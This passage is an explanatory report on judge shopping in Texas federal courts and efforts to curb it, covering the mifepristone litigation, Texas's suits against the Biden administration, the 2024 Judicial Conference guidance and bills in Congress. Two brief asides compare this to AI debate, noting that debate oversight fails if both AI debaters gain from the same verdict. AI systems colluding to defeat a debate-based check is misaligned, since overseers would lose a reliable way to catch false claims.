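The small Texas divisions also drew plaintiffs who wanted to block federal policies. In just over two years, the State of Texas sued the Biden administration at least 29 times in federal courts in Texas, mostly in places where it knew which judge would hear the case. Patent owners had gone to Waco largely for leverage in settlement talks, but Texas and its allies wanted a ruling, because a single judge could suspend a policy for the whole country.

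### Why one judge was enough

A plaintiff can generally sue the federal government in any district where it can show a local connection, according to *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against judge shopping. Until 1988 the plaintiff also needed a connection to the particular division within the district. Congress dropped that requirement, although some districts still impose it. Texas has residents and interests throughout the state, so it could sue in any of its four districts and then pick a division whose only judge it liked.

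The local connection can be slight. In October 2024 Donald Trump, who lived in Florida, sued CBS, a New York company, in Amarillo over its editing of a television interview. Legal Dive reported that he justified the choice by saying CBS had transmitted the interview into the district, as well as elsewhere. A defendant can object that a case belongs in another court, but the judge the plaintiff picked rules on the objection, and the Brennan Center notes that such rulings are difficult to appeal.

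A judge could stop a federal policy everywhere in two ways. One was a nationwide injunction, an order forbidding officials to apply the policy to anyone, which the Supreme Court restricted in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). The other was vacatur, which means setting aside an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make rules. Vacatur removes the rule for everybody, including people who never sued. Opponents who challenged a policy in five courts could therefore block it nationwide by winning in just one.

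### The mifepristone case

The best-known case from Amarillo concerned mifepristone, a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2000 and used in most medication abortions. The lead plaintiff, the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, is a national anti-abortion organisation based in Tennessee. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, the Alliance incorporated in Amarillo and sued the FDA there that November. Texas had already banned medication abortion, so the outcome mattered less in Amarillo than in most of the country.

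Filing in Amarillo guaranteed that the Alliance would get Matthew Kacsmaryk as its judge. He had worked at First Liberty, a religious-liberty law firm, before becoming a judge, and the Brennan Center describes him as a self-proclaimed opponent of abortion. The FDA did not ask him to transfer the case.

In March 2023 Kacsmaryk scheduled a hearing for a Wednesday and told the lawyers not to publicise it until late on Tuesday, the *Washington Post* revealed. Vladeck thinks the public would have reacted quite differently if a randomly drawn judge had done this. A judge may have ordinary reasons, such as security, for keeping a hearing quiet, but it is hard to give him the benefit of the doubt when one side has picked him.

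In April 2023, Kacsmaryk suspended the FDA's approval of mifepristone nationwide, but he delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court then paused all of it during the appeal, so the drug never left the market.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires showing that the defendant's conduct has caused or will soon cause them a real injury. The Alliance's doctors did not prescribe mifepristone. They argued that they might have to treat other doctors' patients for complications, but the Court found the link between the FDA's conduct and that injury too weak. It did not decide whether the FDA had been right to approve the drug.

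Idaho, Kansas and Missouri had joined the case, and in January 2025 Kacsmaryk allowed them to continue it in his court. These states could estimate *p<sub>j</sub>*, the chance of winning before a given judge, better than a plaintiff who knows only which president appointed the judge, because they could read Kacsmaryk's earlier decision on nearly identical claims.

### Twenty-nine suits in seven divisions

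Texas had used this strategy since the last years of the Obama administration. The Texas Tribune's *Under Trump, Texas' foot soldiers became federal judges* (2023) reports that the state had one reliable option at that time, Judge Reed O'Connor, who heard most of the cases in Wichita Falls and Fort Worth. President Trump then appointed judges in seven single-judge divisions of Texas, which gave the state many more courthouses to choose from.

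In March 2023, Vladeck counted Texas's challenges to Biden administration policies. The table gives his figures and the judges a plaintiff could expect in each division at the time Texas sued.

| Division | Suits | Likely judge |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 8 | Drew Tipton |
| Amarillo | 7 | Matthew Kacsmaryk |
| Fort Worth | 4 | One of a few, including Reed O'Connor |
| Galveston | 4 | Jeff Brown |
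| Lubbock | 3 | Wes Hendrix, in most cases |
| Tyler | 2 | One of a few |
| Midland | 1 | David Counts |

Texas filed none of these suits in Austin, where its attorney general has his office and where a plaintiff had an even chance of drawing a judge appointed by a Democratic president. It also filed none in Houston, Dallas, San Antonio or El Paso, though many of the cases were about immigration and El Paso is on the border.

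By Vladeck's count, 20 of the 29 suits went to the four divisions that each had a single judge. In a court filing quoted in Law&Crime's *The federal judiciary is trying to put a stop to 'judge shopping'*, the Justice Department counted 28 suits in the same seven divisions, 18 of them before a judge Texas could identify in advance. As a party to these cases, the department had a motive to make the pattern look bad, but its total is slightly lower than Vladeck's.

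A lawyer from the Texas attorney general's office openly told Judge Tipton that the state had sued in Victoria "because of our experience with you". The Justice Department asked Tipton to move that case, a challenge to an immigration programme, to another court. He refused, largely because the department had not accused him of bias. Vladeck objects that the department was complaining about Texas's conduct, not the judge's. A fair-minded judge's reluctance to call himself tainted is understandable, but Tipton's reasoning would leave a defendant with no remedy unless it accused the judge hearing its case of bias.

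An earlier Victoria case shows how long a chosen judge can block a policy before a higher court overturns the ruling. Texas challenged the Biden administration's priorities for immigration enforcement, and Tipton blocked them nationwide in June 2022. At the Supreme Court, Justice Kagan reminded the state's lawyer that Texas had picked the judge whose findings he was relying on. The Court overturned the ruling in June 2023, again for lack of standing. Unlike in the mifepristone case, it had not paused the order in the meantime, so the government went without its policy for a year.

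### How far judges differ

Choosing a judge helps a litigant only if judges would decide the same dispute differently. Klerman (2025), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, measured such differences in challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. His cases came from a list kept by the online journal *Just Security*, covering 20 January to 24 August 2025. He used only rulings that granted or refused an injunction or a temporary restraining order, and appeals from those rulings. A research assistant coded each judge's vote as for or against the government, counting partial relief from a trial judge as a vote against.

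In the district and appeals courts, Trump's appointees sided with the government in 58% of their 19 votes. Appointees of other Republican presidents did so in 29% of 21 votes, and appointees of Democratic presidents in 21%. If the two groups of Republican appointees did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). The gap between the other Republican appointees and the Democratic ones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

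Age made a bigger difference. Trump appointees aged 55 or younger cast 8 of 10 votes (80%) for the government, and older ones cast 3 of 9 (33%). Klerman's preferred explanation is that younger judges hope for promotion and vote in ways the president will like, but they may simply hold different views. He reports a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives about 0.07.

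The study is also a limited guide to the Texas suits because it covers challenges to Trump's policies, whereas Texas was suing Biden, and has no separate figures for Texas or any single judge. The judges also did not all decide the same cases, so some of the gap may come from differences between the policies before them. Klerman cites research on other subjects that found gaps in the same direction, including Zalman Rothschild's study of religious-freedom claims, in which Trump's appointees upheld 77%, other Republican appointees 44% and Democratic appointees 7%.

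### The defence of the practice

Ho compares the only judge in a division to the only supermarket in a small town, which is not an illegal monopoly. He argues that Congress decided where federal courts should sit and that no statute forbids giving a division's cases to its only judge. Lawyers also have a duty, he says, to file where their clients are most likely to win, so on this view Texas did what any competent plaintiff would do.

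Ho also argues that the other side does the same. The Biden Justice Department sued Texas over a floating barrier in the Rio Grande near Del Rio, which has a federal court, but filed more than 200 miles away in Austin. California's attorney general files certain suits in San Francisco rather than Sacramento, and Maryland's files some in Greenbelt rather than Baltimore. Ho says a plaintiff in San Francisco or Greenbelt was certain to draw a judge appointed by a president of a particular party.

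In Ho's best example, which is older, civil rights lawyers in Texas spent decades filing in whichever division gave them Judge William Wayne Justice, who ordered reforms of the state's prisons and juvenile justice system. One of the lawyers, David Richards, recalled following the judge from Tyler to Sherman and then to Paris, Texas, as the court changed its assignments. The University of Texas later named a public-interest law centre after him. Ho concludes that the critics object to conservative results and not to judge shopping itself.

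He thinks the real danger is judges who bend their rulings to attract cases, as some have in patent and bankruptcy law. He counted at least 28 times that appeals courts had overruled the Waco court's refusal to transfer a case, and none for the Amarillo court. Appeals courts also review constitutional rulings without deferring to the trial judge, but they do defer on matters such as lawyers' fees. If the problem is that one judge can block a policy nationwide, he would end nationwide orders by all judges, including those in big cities.

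O'Connor defended the practice in a September 2024 speech to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. Bloomberg Law's *Political pressure drives forum shopping policy key judge says* reported that he said the 2024 guidance, which his district had declined to follow, came from "external political criticism" and would have made it harder for people in the district to reach a court. According to Legal Dive, he also said the guidance abandoned the idea that judges do their best to apply the law faithfully.

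### A pool or a person

Vladeck answers that Democratic attorneys general usually sued Trump in their own states, as California did in Oakland, where its attorney general has an office. None of them regularly used single-judge divisions. The Brennan Center compares choosing a friendly district to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random panel, and filing in a single-judge division like Amarillo to a prosecutor picking the jurors himself.

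The analogy fits San Francisco less well if every judge there was appointed by presidents of one party. Rothschild's figures suggest that choosing a party can matter a great deal on some questions. Klerman's suggest that it can matter much less than choosing a person, since Trump's younger and older appointees differed by more than the average Republican and Democratic appointees did. Klerman's figures cover few votes, so they only hint that knowing who the judge is helps predict rulings beyond knowing the appointing president's party.

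The Brennan Center also argues that plaintiffs have a reason to moderate their claims when they don't know which judge will hear the case, because they need arguments that several kinds of judge could accept. If they know the judge, they can bring the most extreme theory that judge might adopt.

Judge Justice's cases are harder for the critics to explain. Vladeck wrote that he knew of no earlier period in which plaintiffs regularly steered nationwide claims to particular judges. That may be literally correct, since Justice's main cases concerned Texas institutions, but the lawyers who brought them used the same method to choose their judge. Ho has shown that liberals shopped for judges too, which is a good reason to apply a rule against it to everyone rather than to have no rule.

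His evidence on appeals is also weaker than it looks. No transfer petition from Amarillo succeeded, but that means little when defendants such as the FDA never asked for a transfer. Fresh review corrected the Victoria ruling on enforcement priorities, but only after a year. In reply to O'Connor's charge of political pressure, Vladeck wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that the guidance grew out of a process that began in 2021, when senators from both parties complained about patent cases in Waco.

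### The Galveston rule

In 2023 Jeff Brown, the only judge in Galveston, announced on his own initiative that in any case with "no obvious factual nexus" to his division, he would give the plaintiff 14 days to explain the connection. The defendant would then have a week to respond, and Brown would decide whether to transfer the case. Defendants no longer had to raise the issue themselves and risk offending the judge by asking for a transfer.

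The Brennan Center reports that advocacy groups have since stopped seeking nationwide injunctions in his court. That is an encouraging result for a rule that needed nobody else's approval. But such a rule works only when the judge does not want the cases, and plaintiffs could still go to Amarillo.

### The Justice Department's own filings

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the federal government itself began seeking orders in the Northern District of Texas. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy*, the *New York Times* reporter Mattathias Schwartz pointed out that the administration attacks judges as "rogue" when they block its policies nationwide, but seeks similar orders in North Texas. O'Connor had complained in his 2024 speech that the Justice Department, then under Biden, was a "frequent forum shopper".

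The fastest example came on 22 June 2026. Texas and America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the Justice Department in Wichita Falls over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely. The department agreed with the plaintiffs, and O'Connor ruled for them the same day, García and Runnels (2026) reported in *Paxton, Trump adviser's org win bid to block immigration rule*. Texas filed at 1:51 p.m., the two sides made a joint request at 2:59, and O'Connor granted much of it at 6:29, according to Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours to Box*. He also barred future administrations from issuing such a rule unless a statute expressly allowed it.

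A Justice Department official said the department settled because it thought Texas was right. Immigration lawyers expected the settlement to have a limited practical effect because the administration had already curtailed the practice. Monica Haymond, a law professor at Northwestern, said governments have made friendly settlements since the Carter years, but she found the speed and breadth of this one unusual and noted that nobody was left to appeal. The plaintiff and the defendant wanted the same judge and the same result. An AI debate would fail in a similar way if both debaters gained from the same verdict, since Irving and colleagues rely on an opponent who benefits from exposing a false claim.

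The department also took a dispute over medical records to Texas. In 2025 it sent more than 20 subpoenas to providers of gender-affirming care for minors. By July 2026, at least eight federal court decisions in six states had quashed such subpoenas, according to The Stanford Daily's *Judge blocks DOJ's request for medical records of Stanford's transgender minors* (2026). The department asked a court in Fort Worth to enforce its subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital, some 1,500 miles away. Erin in the Morning's *DOJ Files In Texas To Force RI Hospital To Hand Over Trans*, a report from an advocacy newsletter, identifies the legal basis as a provision that allows enforcement wherever the investigation is being carried out, and the department can choose that place.

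Fort Worth has more than one judge. The journalist Chris Geidner, quoted by Raw Story, wrote that the petition was almost certain to go to either O'Connor or Mark Pittman, a Trump appointee. It went to O'Connor, who upheld the subpoena, while a federal judge in Rhode Island quashed it.

The department then obtained grand jury subpoenas in the Northern District of Texas for records from hospitals in New York and California. On 2 July, Judge Casey Pitts, a Biden appointee in California, blocked the subpoena for records from Stanford's children's hospital. Law Dork's *Second federal judge blocks DOJ from getting trans minors' info* quotes his conclusion that the department had gone to Texas to avoid another loss and notes that he cited O'Connor's remark about frequent forum shoppers.

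The department's legal position has also had support outside Texas. In August a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, revived a similar subpoena against QueerDoc, a telehealth provider. Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care* (2026) reported the majority's view that a president may align law enforcement with his policy goals. The panel left QueerDoc's other objections to the trial court. The decision makes it harder to claim that only a hand-picked judge could rule for the department, but it doesn't explain why the department filed in Fort Worth.

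O'Connor has not granted every request. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sued a transgender health association in his court, more than a month after Judge James Boasberg in Washington, D.C., ruled for the association in its own suit against the commission. The commission then asked O'Connor for an order barring the association from seeking relief in any court except his own, the Fifth Circuit and the Supreme Court, similar to an order he had issued earlier in the year in the Rhode Island Hospital case. Law Dork's *The Trump admin went so far Thursday night* reports that he consulted Boasberg and put the request on hold the next day.

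That case has also reached the First Circuit, the appeals court for Rhode Island. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States*, one of the court's judges asked, "Is forum shopping evidence of bad faith?" The judges also tried to work out what would happen to the hospital if their ruling conflicted with the Fifth Circuit's.

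## What did the 2024 guidance ask of courts, and did it work?

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference asked federal district courts to draw a judge from the whole district whenever a lawsuit could block a law across a state or the country. Most districts seem to follow this advice. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo and Wichita Falls, rejected it, and the Conference could not make the district comply.

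### From patents to federal policy

The policy grew out of the complaints about Waco. In his year-end report for 2021, Chief Justice Roberts weighed the local ties that divisions provide against the Judicial Conference's long support for random assignment and generalist judges. IPWatchdog's *Judicial Conference Policy on Random Case Assignments Prompted by Tillis/Roberts Complaints* (2024) traces the policy to Roberts and Senator Tillis.

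By 2023 many lawyers were just as worried about challenges to federal policy. A resolution in the American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* (2023) urged courts to stop sending suits over state or federal laws to a predictable judge if any party objected within a reasonable time, and to draw a judge from the whole district instead. In September the Brennan Center and Amanda Shanor, a professor at the Wharton School, went further and asked for a binding federal rule in Shanor's *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (2023).

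That December, the Justice Department backed the idea in a letter. *Random Case Assignment* (2023) warned that divisions with only one or two judges can undermine confidence in the courts. Eighteen months later, under a new president, the department was filing in Wichita Falls.

The Conference sent Congress its own study of patent case assignment in October 2023 and approved its new policy in March 2024. According to Van Tatenhove's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (2024), the memorandum that later sent the policy to the courts, the study concluded that the most effective tools for random assignment were the practices that district courts adopt for themselves under Section 137. The committee behind the study thought courts would benefit from guidance and should review their practices regularly.

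### What the text covers

The policy says that courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to civil suits that seek to bar or require the enforcement of a state law throughout the state or a federal law throughout the country. "Law" includes regulations, policies and executive orders. Judge Gregory Van Tatenhove, who chaired the Conference's committee on court administration, explained that such suits affect people far beyond the parties and their community, so there is no compelling need for a local judge.

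The committee added looser advice for all civil cases. It asked courts to publish their assignment rules and to avoid any practice that makes it likely that a case will go to a particular judge, unless the case should be heard in a particular place. The advice doesn't apply to criminal cases, which raise different considerations, or to bankruptcy cases, which the committee was still studying.

Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* reported that critics had attacked the Conference's first announcement for seeming to leave out patent and bankruptcy cases. The memorandum mentions patent cases only in its general advice, so its specific request for district-wide assignment still does not cover ordinary patent infringement suits.

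The committee lists several ways to avoid a predictable judge. A court can use district-wide assignment for every case or for certain categories, or the judge of a single-judge division can share its cases with judges from elsewhere. Sharing is the weakest of these, and a little more algebra shows by how much. Suppose a district has *n* judges with equal shares, and a plaintiff's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> before one favourable judge and *p*<sub>0</sub> before each of the others. If the favourable judge receives a share *w* of one division's cases, the plaintiff who files there instead of facing a district-wide draw gains

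(*w* − 1/*n*)(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

The table below applies this to the invented district from earlier, with ten judges and chances of 90% and 50%. The shares are real and have been in force since August 2026. They come from the Western District's order for Waco and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Second Amended Division of Work Order* (2026).

| Favourable judge's share | Division where a judge has that share | Chance of winning | Selection gain |
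|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Galveston | 90% | 36 points |
| 70% | Waco (civil cases other than patents) | 78% | 24 points |
| 50% | Victoria | 70% | 16 points |
| 33% | Laredo | 63% | 9 points |
| 10% | None (district-wide draw) | 54% | 0 |

A plaintiff whose preferred judge splits a division evenly with one colleague therefore keeps almost half of the original advantage.

### Requests that come late

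A rule that depends on what the plaintiff asks for gives the plaintiff a reason to ask for it later. The committee suggests that courts adopt an order or local rule with three safeguards:

- A plaintiff who wants statewide or nationwide relief from the start says so on the civil cover sheet, the form that accompanies a new lawsuit.
- A party who asks for such relief later displays the request prominently in the caption, the heading at the top of the motion.
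- If the request comes within 30 days of the opening of the case, or before anything significant has happened in it, the judge sends the case back to the clerk for a district-wide draw.

A clinic might sue in Amarillo over a federal rule and at first ask for relief only for itself. The case would go to Kacsmaryk. If the clinic asked him two weeks later to block the rule nationwide, the suggested provision would have him return the case, and the clerk would draw again from all the judges in the district. But if the clinic waited until day 40, after he had held a hearing, he could keep the case.

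A plaintiff trying to stop a rule before it takes effect may not be able to wait 40 days. A court could also close the gap by sending the case back whenever the request arrives, because the committee offers the 30 days only as an example. But that would waste work if the judge had already spent months on the case.

Another possible gap in the wording concerns vacatur, which sets a rule aside for everyone. The policy covers suits that seek to bar enforcement "by declaratory judgment and/or any form of injunctive relief", and vacatur is strictly speaking neither. Given the policy's purpose, most judges would probably treat a request for vacatur as covered, but a plaintiff who wanted to stay in Amarillo could argue that it isn't.

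The policy also leaves out cases that don't challenge a law, such as Trump's suit against CBS in Amarillo and the Justice Department's petition in Fort Worth for the Rhode Island hospital's records. And the safeguards rely on the people with the least reason to want them, because the plaintiff fills in the cover sheet and the judge whom the plaintiff chose decides whether to give the case up.

### Tuesday's announcement and Friday's memorandum

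On 12 March, U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced that the Judicial Conference "has strengthened the policy governing random case assignment", limiting litigants' ability to choose their judges. Under the policy, judges "would be assigned" from the whole district in "all civil actions that seek to bar or mandate state or federal actions". Many readers took the policy for a binding rule.

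The memorandum followed on Friday 15 March. It limited the policy to cases about statewide and nationwide enforcement, and said the policy "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion". *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* (Anderson and Gugliuzza, 2024) describes the days in between as a time of confusion about what the policy covered. It praises the aim but sees at least three major flaws in how the Conference acted.

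ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported that a direct mandate would have conflicted with chief judges' authority over assignments. Russell Wheeler, a courts specialist at the Brookings Institution, thought the Judicial Conference was relying on 28 U.S.C. § 331, which lets it send courts "suggestions and recommendations".

The memorandum probably changed the presentation of the policy more than its substance. It quotes the policy as the Conference approved it, and that text already says "should", but the press release had made the recommendation sound like a rule. The change still looks like a retreat under pressure, since Republican senators had attacked the announcement before the memorandum came out.

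### The Northern District refuses

Senators Mitch McConnell, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis wrote to several chief judges that month. The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024) quotes their reminder that "Judicial Conference policy is not legislation". They argued that Congress has the power to decide how courts assign cases and had delegated it to the district courts. They were right about the law, as the memorandum acknowledges, but their argument doesn't settle how a court should use its discretion. Senate Democrats wrote to the Conference, urging it to defend the policy.

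Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the Northern District of Texas on 21 March to adopt the policy. The district's judges met on 27 March, and two days later David Godbey, then the chief judge, replied that they had decided "not to make any change to our case assignment process at this time" (KERA News, *North Texas federal court won't adopt guidelines to curb judge shopping*, 2024).

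Godbey also said he knew the public suspected improper judge shopping in single-judge divisions, but that the district was too large for random assignment to be practical. Schumer replied that the policy applied only to certain civil cases. In a 2023 letter published by Senate Democrats, he had already cited the Northern District of New York as a large district that uses random assignment, and had added that with electronic filing, the division where a case is filed need not determine which judge hears it.

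Vladeck counted 29 suits that Texas filed against the Biden administration, of which 14 went to Amarillo, Lubbock and Fort Worth, all in the Northern District. That is fewer than seven a year. Other plaintiffs filed similar suits, so the real total was higher, but a court with more than ten judges could surely have managed the travel. Nobody had asked the court to draw judges from the whole district for every car accident and employment dispute, where the objection about travel would be stronger.

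ABA Journal reported that Judge James Ho, the defender of single-judge divisions, called the policy the result of political pressure. O'Connor made the same complaint in his September 2024 speech. In August 2025 he succeeded Godbey as chief judge, as Shrake (2025) reported in *Chief Judge O'Connor to Lead Northern District Court*. He is now responsible for enforcing the district's assignment rules, and he also receives every case filed in Wichita Falls. In September 2026, KERA News reported that the district still assigned cases by division.

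### Which courts changed their rules

Shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*, CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* reported that almost every federal district court followed the guidance. Vladeck told the network there was "really only one invisible holdout", the Northern District of Texas.

The federal district court in Massachusetts clearly changed its practice in February 2025, when it ordered random assignment for suits seeking to bar or require nationwide enforcement of a federal law. Before then, liberal plaintiffs could have picked their judge by filing in Springfield or Worcester, which each had a single district judge, appointed by Obama and Biden respectively. The court removed that option a few weeks after opponents of Trump's order on birthright citizenship had sued in the state, when liberal plaintiffs had more reason to use it.

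"Almost every" court is too generous for Texas. Under the Southern District's August 2026 order, Jeff Brown still receives all cases filed in Galveston, with no exception for suits over state or federal policy. Brown's practice of questioning cases without a local connection gives some protection, but a successor could drop it. In the Western District, David Counts keeps every case filed in Midland-Odessa. Either court could have dealt with policy suits in a separate order, so these assignments don't prove that the courts ignore the guidance, but they suggest some caution about a count that finds only one holdout.

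Case assignment in Victoria has changed more. Texas filed more of its suits against the Biden administration there than at any other courthouse, when Drew Tipton was the likely judge. Two judges based in Corpus Christi now share Victoria's cases equally, and Tipton receives none of them. He receives 5.44% of the cases filed in Houston, so a plaintiff who wants him has about one chance in eighteen. The court attributed its latest adjustments to the arrival of two new judges, so the guidance may not have caused the change.

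Many other courts did not need the guidance. According to Shanor's proposal, the Western District of Missouri and the Northern District of New York already drew from all their judges for every case. Northern California did so for categories including patents and securities class actions, Maine for cases in which the state was a party, and Montana for most election cases. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of how many courts changed their behaviour. Voluntary rules for AI debates could likewise look successful if most of the developers that signed up had never wanted to choose their judges.

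### Did plaintiffs stop shopping?

The guidance is meant to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge. *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, instead reduces what a plaintiff can win from a chosen judge. According to Lawfare, the ruling means that a nationwide injunction may go no further than is necessary to protect the parties to the case. A plaintiff who wants to stop a regulation for everyone can still ask the court to vacate it, so a good part of the benefit of choosing a judge remains.

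Daniel and Alex Klerman's *Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* measures how far plaintiffs chose their courts and judges in challenges to immigration policy under Biden and Trump (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping*, 2026). Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both went forum shopping, but only conservatives went judge shopping. On the evidence available, which the Klermans call limited, neither the guidance nor *CASA* has curbed either practice.

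Biden left office ten months after the guidance appeared, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about its effect. Since then, most challenges to federal immigration policy have come from the left, whose lawyers weren't choosing individual judges before the guidance either, so their behaviour can't show whether it restrains anyone. A better test will come when conservatives next sue a Democratic administration. Patent owners or opponents of abortion drugs might also respond differently from people challenging immigration policy.

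CBS News also found that Victoria and Amarillo were the first and third most common venues for challenges to Biden's policies, while suits against Trump went mostly to larger courts. Of the more than 300 suits CBS was tracking in Trump's second term, 34 were in Massachusetts, the most common district after Washington, D.C. The figures for the earlier years cover only cases the government appealed, so they overrepresent courts where it lost.

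It is less clear why liberals have held back. The Brennan Center says they have fewer opportunities, because most single-judge divisions have conservative judges. But research by Christian Helmers and Brian Love, described in Santa Clara University's *Leavey Professor Christian Helmers Teams with Santa Clara Law Professor Brian Love*, identified almost a dozen such divisions with a relatively liberal judge, and a plaintiff needs only a handful. Liberal lawyers may be more reluctant to do what their own side has condemned, or a friendly judge may help them less if the regional appeals court is likely to reverse.

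The practice has continued in North Texas. On 4 June 2025 the federal government sued Texas in Wichita Falls over a state law meant to help young immigrants go to college. The Texas Tribune's *The Texas redistricting fight has been the backdrop for the Trump administration* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general joined the government within hours in asking O'Connor to declare the law unconstitutional, and that O'Connor quickly agreed. The suit sought to block a state law statewide, so it fits the first half of the policy. If the district had adopted the policy, the clerk would have drawn the judge from the whole district.

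A year after *CASA* limited injunctions, Texas and the Justice Department got their same-day ruling on deportation cases from the same judge. Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours* notes that he both struck down the existing rule and barred a new one. Limits on injunctions do little to prevent such rulings when the defendant wants to lose.

These two suits show how little a recommendation achieves when a court disagrees with it. The Northern District never tried district-wide assignment, so the suits are not evidence that it fails.

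### Making it binding

The American Bar Association's version would affect the fewest cases, because the court would draw again only if somebody objected. A local dispute in Amarillo would normally stay there. An ordinary transfer request depends on whether the chosen judge thinks another court is more convenient, but this objection would not. The weakness of this version is that it relies on someone objecting, which neither side may want to do in a friendly lawsuit. In both Wichita Falls cases, the plaintiff and the defendant were content with O'Connor, so nobody would have objected unless an outsider had managed to join the case in time.

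Shanor and the Brennan Center would require a random draw, whether or not anyone objected, whenever a plaintiff seeks an injunction or declaration that may reach beyond the district. This rule is broader than the guidance and could cover a patent owner who seeks an injunction against nationwide sales. A patent owner could avoid it by asking only for money, which is what most of the plaintiffs in Waco wanted anyway.

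They also offer a narrower version, which would apply to injunctions reaching beyond the district if at least one plaintiff was a government body, lived outside the division, or was an organisation with members outside it. This would still have covered all of Texas's suits, and probably the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine's, while leaving a local rancher's challenge with the local judge. But the court would have to investigate who the plaintiffs are before assigning a judge, and a group could try to avoid the rule by finding a local plaintiff to sue alone.

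A federal rule has to go through public comment, which is slow but would reveal practical problems such as travel. The senators who opposed the guidance would presumably object again that Section 137 leaves case assignment to each court. Congress can remove that objection by amending Section 137.

### The bills in Congress

Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2024) in April 2024. It would require a random draw from the whole district in challenges to a federal law nationwide or a state law statewide. Its list of remedies includes "vacate" and "set aside", which would close the possible gap in the guidance. Plaintiffs could still forum shop by choosing a district whose judges mostly agreed with them. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on 10 April and was still pending there at its last recorded action, according to LegiScan's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2024).

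McConnell's bill, introduced the same day, aimed to reduce what litigants could gain from judge shopping. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Stop Helping Outcome Preferences Act*, would limit injunctions and change where patent owners and bankrupt companies may file. According to The Texas Tribune, an injunction could cover only the parties or the judge's own area, and lawyers could face sanctions if a disciplinary body of judges found that they had shopped for a judge. McConnell argued that the real problem was the power of "single judges everywhere" to issue national orders.

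If one judge could no longer stop a policy for the whole country, Amarillo would attract fewer national lawsuits. But an unlawful policy would continue to apply to people who hadn't sued until they brought their own cases. *CASA* has since done much of what McConnell wanted on injunctions, and the Klermans' early evidence suggests that it hasn't been enough. Another bill on the subject, the No Rogue Rulings Act, has passed the House and was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July (Rogers 2026).

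The newest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *BOASBERG Act* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican. It is named after James Boasberg, the Washington judge whom Schmitt calls "the poster child for a rogue judge". Boasberg's court already assigns cases at random, according to Shanor's proposal. *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026), from Schmitt's office, says the bill would require random assignment of all civil cases, so that no party, lawyer or judge could influence who hears one. It would also require random panels in the appeals courts and require courts to publish their procedures.

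A duty to assign cases at random would change nothing in Amarillo, where the draw includes only one judge, unless the statute also required the draw to cover the whole district. With that requirement, the bill would prevent more judge shopping than any other district-level proposal, including shopping in patent suits in Marshall and Midland-Odessa. It would also require the most travel and lose the most local knowledge, because car accident cases would go into the same draw as challenges to national policy.

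Schmitt's bill would also move a case to a new district judge whenever the Supreme Court overturned the original judge's ruling. This would reassure a winner who expected grudging treatment from the original judge, but the new judge would have to learn the case from the beginning. Bublé (2026) reports in *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* that court observers doubt the bill would make much difference.

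### More judges, or a larger pool

Congress could also require three judges to hear a case together, as it does for some disputes over electoral districts. In those disputes, the chief judge of the circuit selects two colleagues to sit with the judge who first received the case. Suppose the plaintiff from the invented district has picked the favourable judge, who has a 90% chance of siding with the plaintiff, and the other two judges each have a 50% chance. If the three vote independently, the plaintiff's chance of winning a majority is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. A panel that includes the chosen judge leaves the same selection gain as splitting the division's cases between two judges, and it uses three judges' time on every case. Selecting the other two judges also gives the chief judge considerable influence. Drawing all three at random would be safer, although it takes longer to find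 a date when three judges can sit.

The *Restoring Judicial Separation of Powers Act*, from the office of Rep. Casten, describes a much larger panel. Its thirteen judges, one drawn from each of the twelve regional appeals courts plus a chief judge drawn from the same courts, would serve for a year from each October. At least 70% of them, or ten judges, would have to agree before the panel could affirm a decision striking down an Act of Congress. Plaintiffs could hardly choose such a panel by choosing a courthouse. But they would know its members for the whole year, so a plaintiff who disliked them in June could wait for the October draw.

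Two bills from 2023, cited in Shanor's proposal, would have given the federal court in Washington, D.C., jurisdiction over all suits for injunctions or declarations against federal laws. Plaintiffs could no longer choose between Amarillo and San Francisco, and the D.C. court assigns cases to judges at random. The same group of judges would also rule on every national policy, and people from the rest of the country would have to litigate in the capital.

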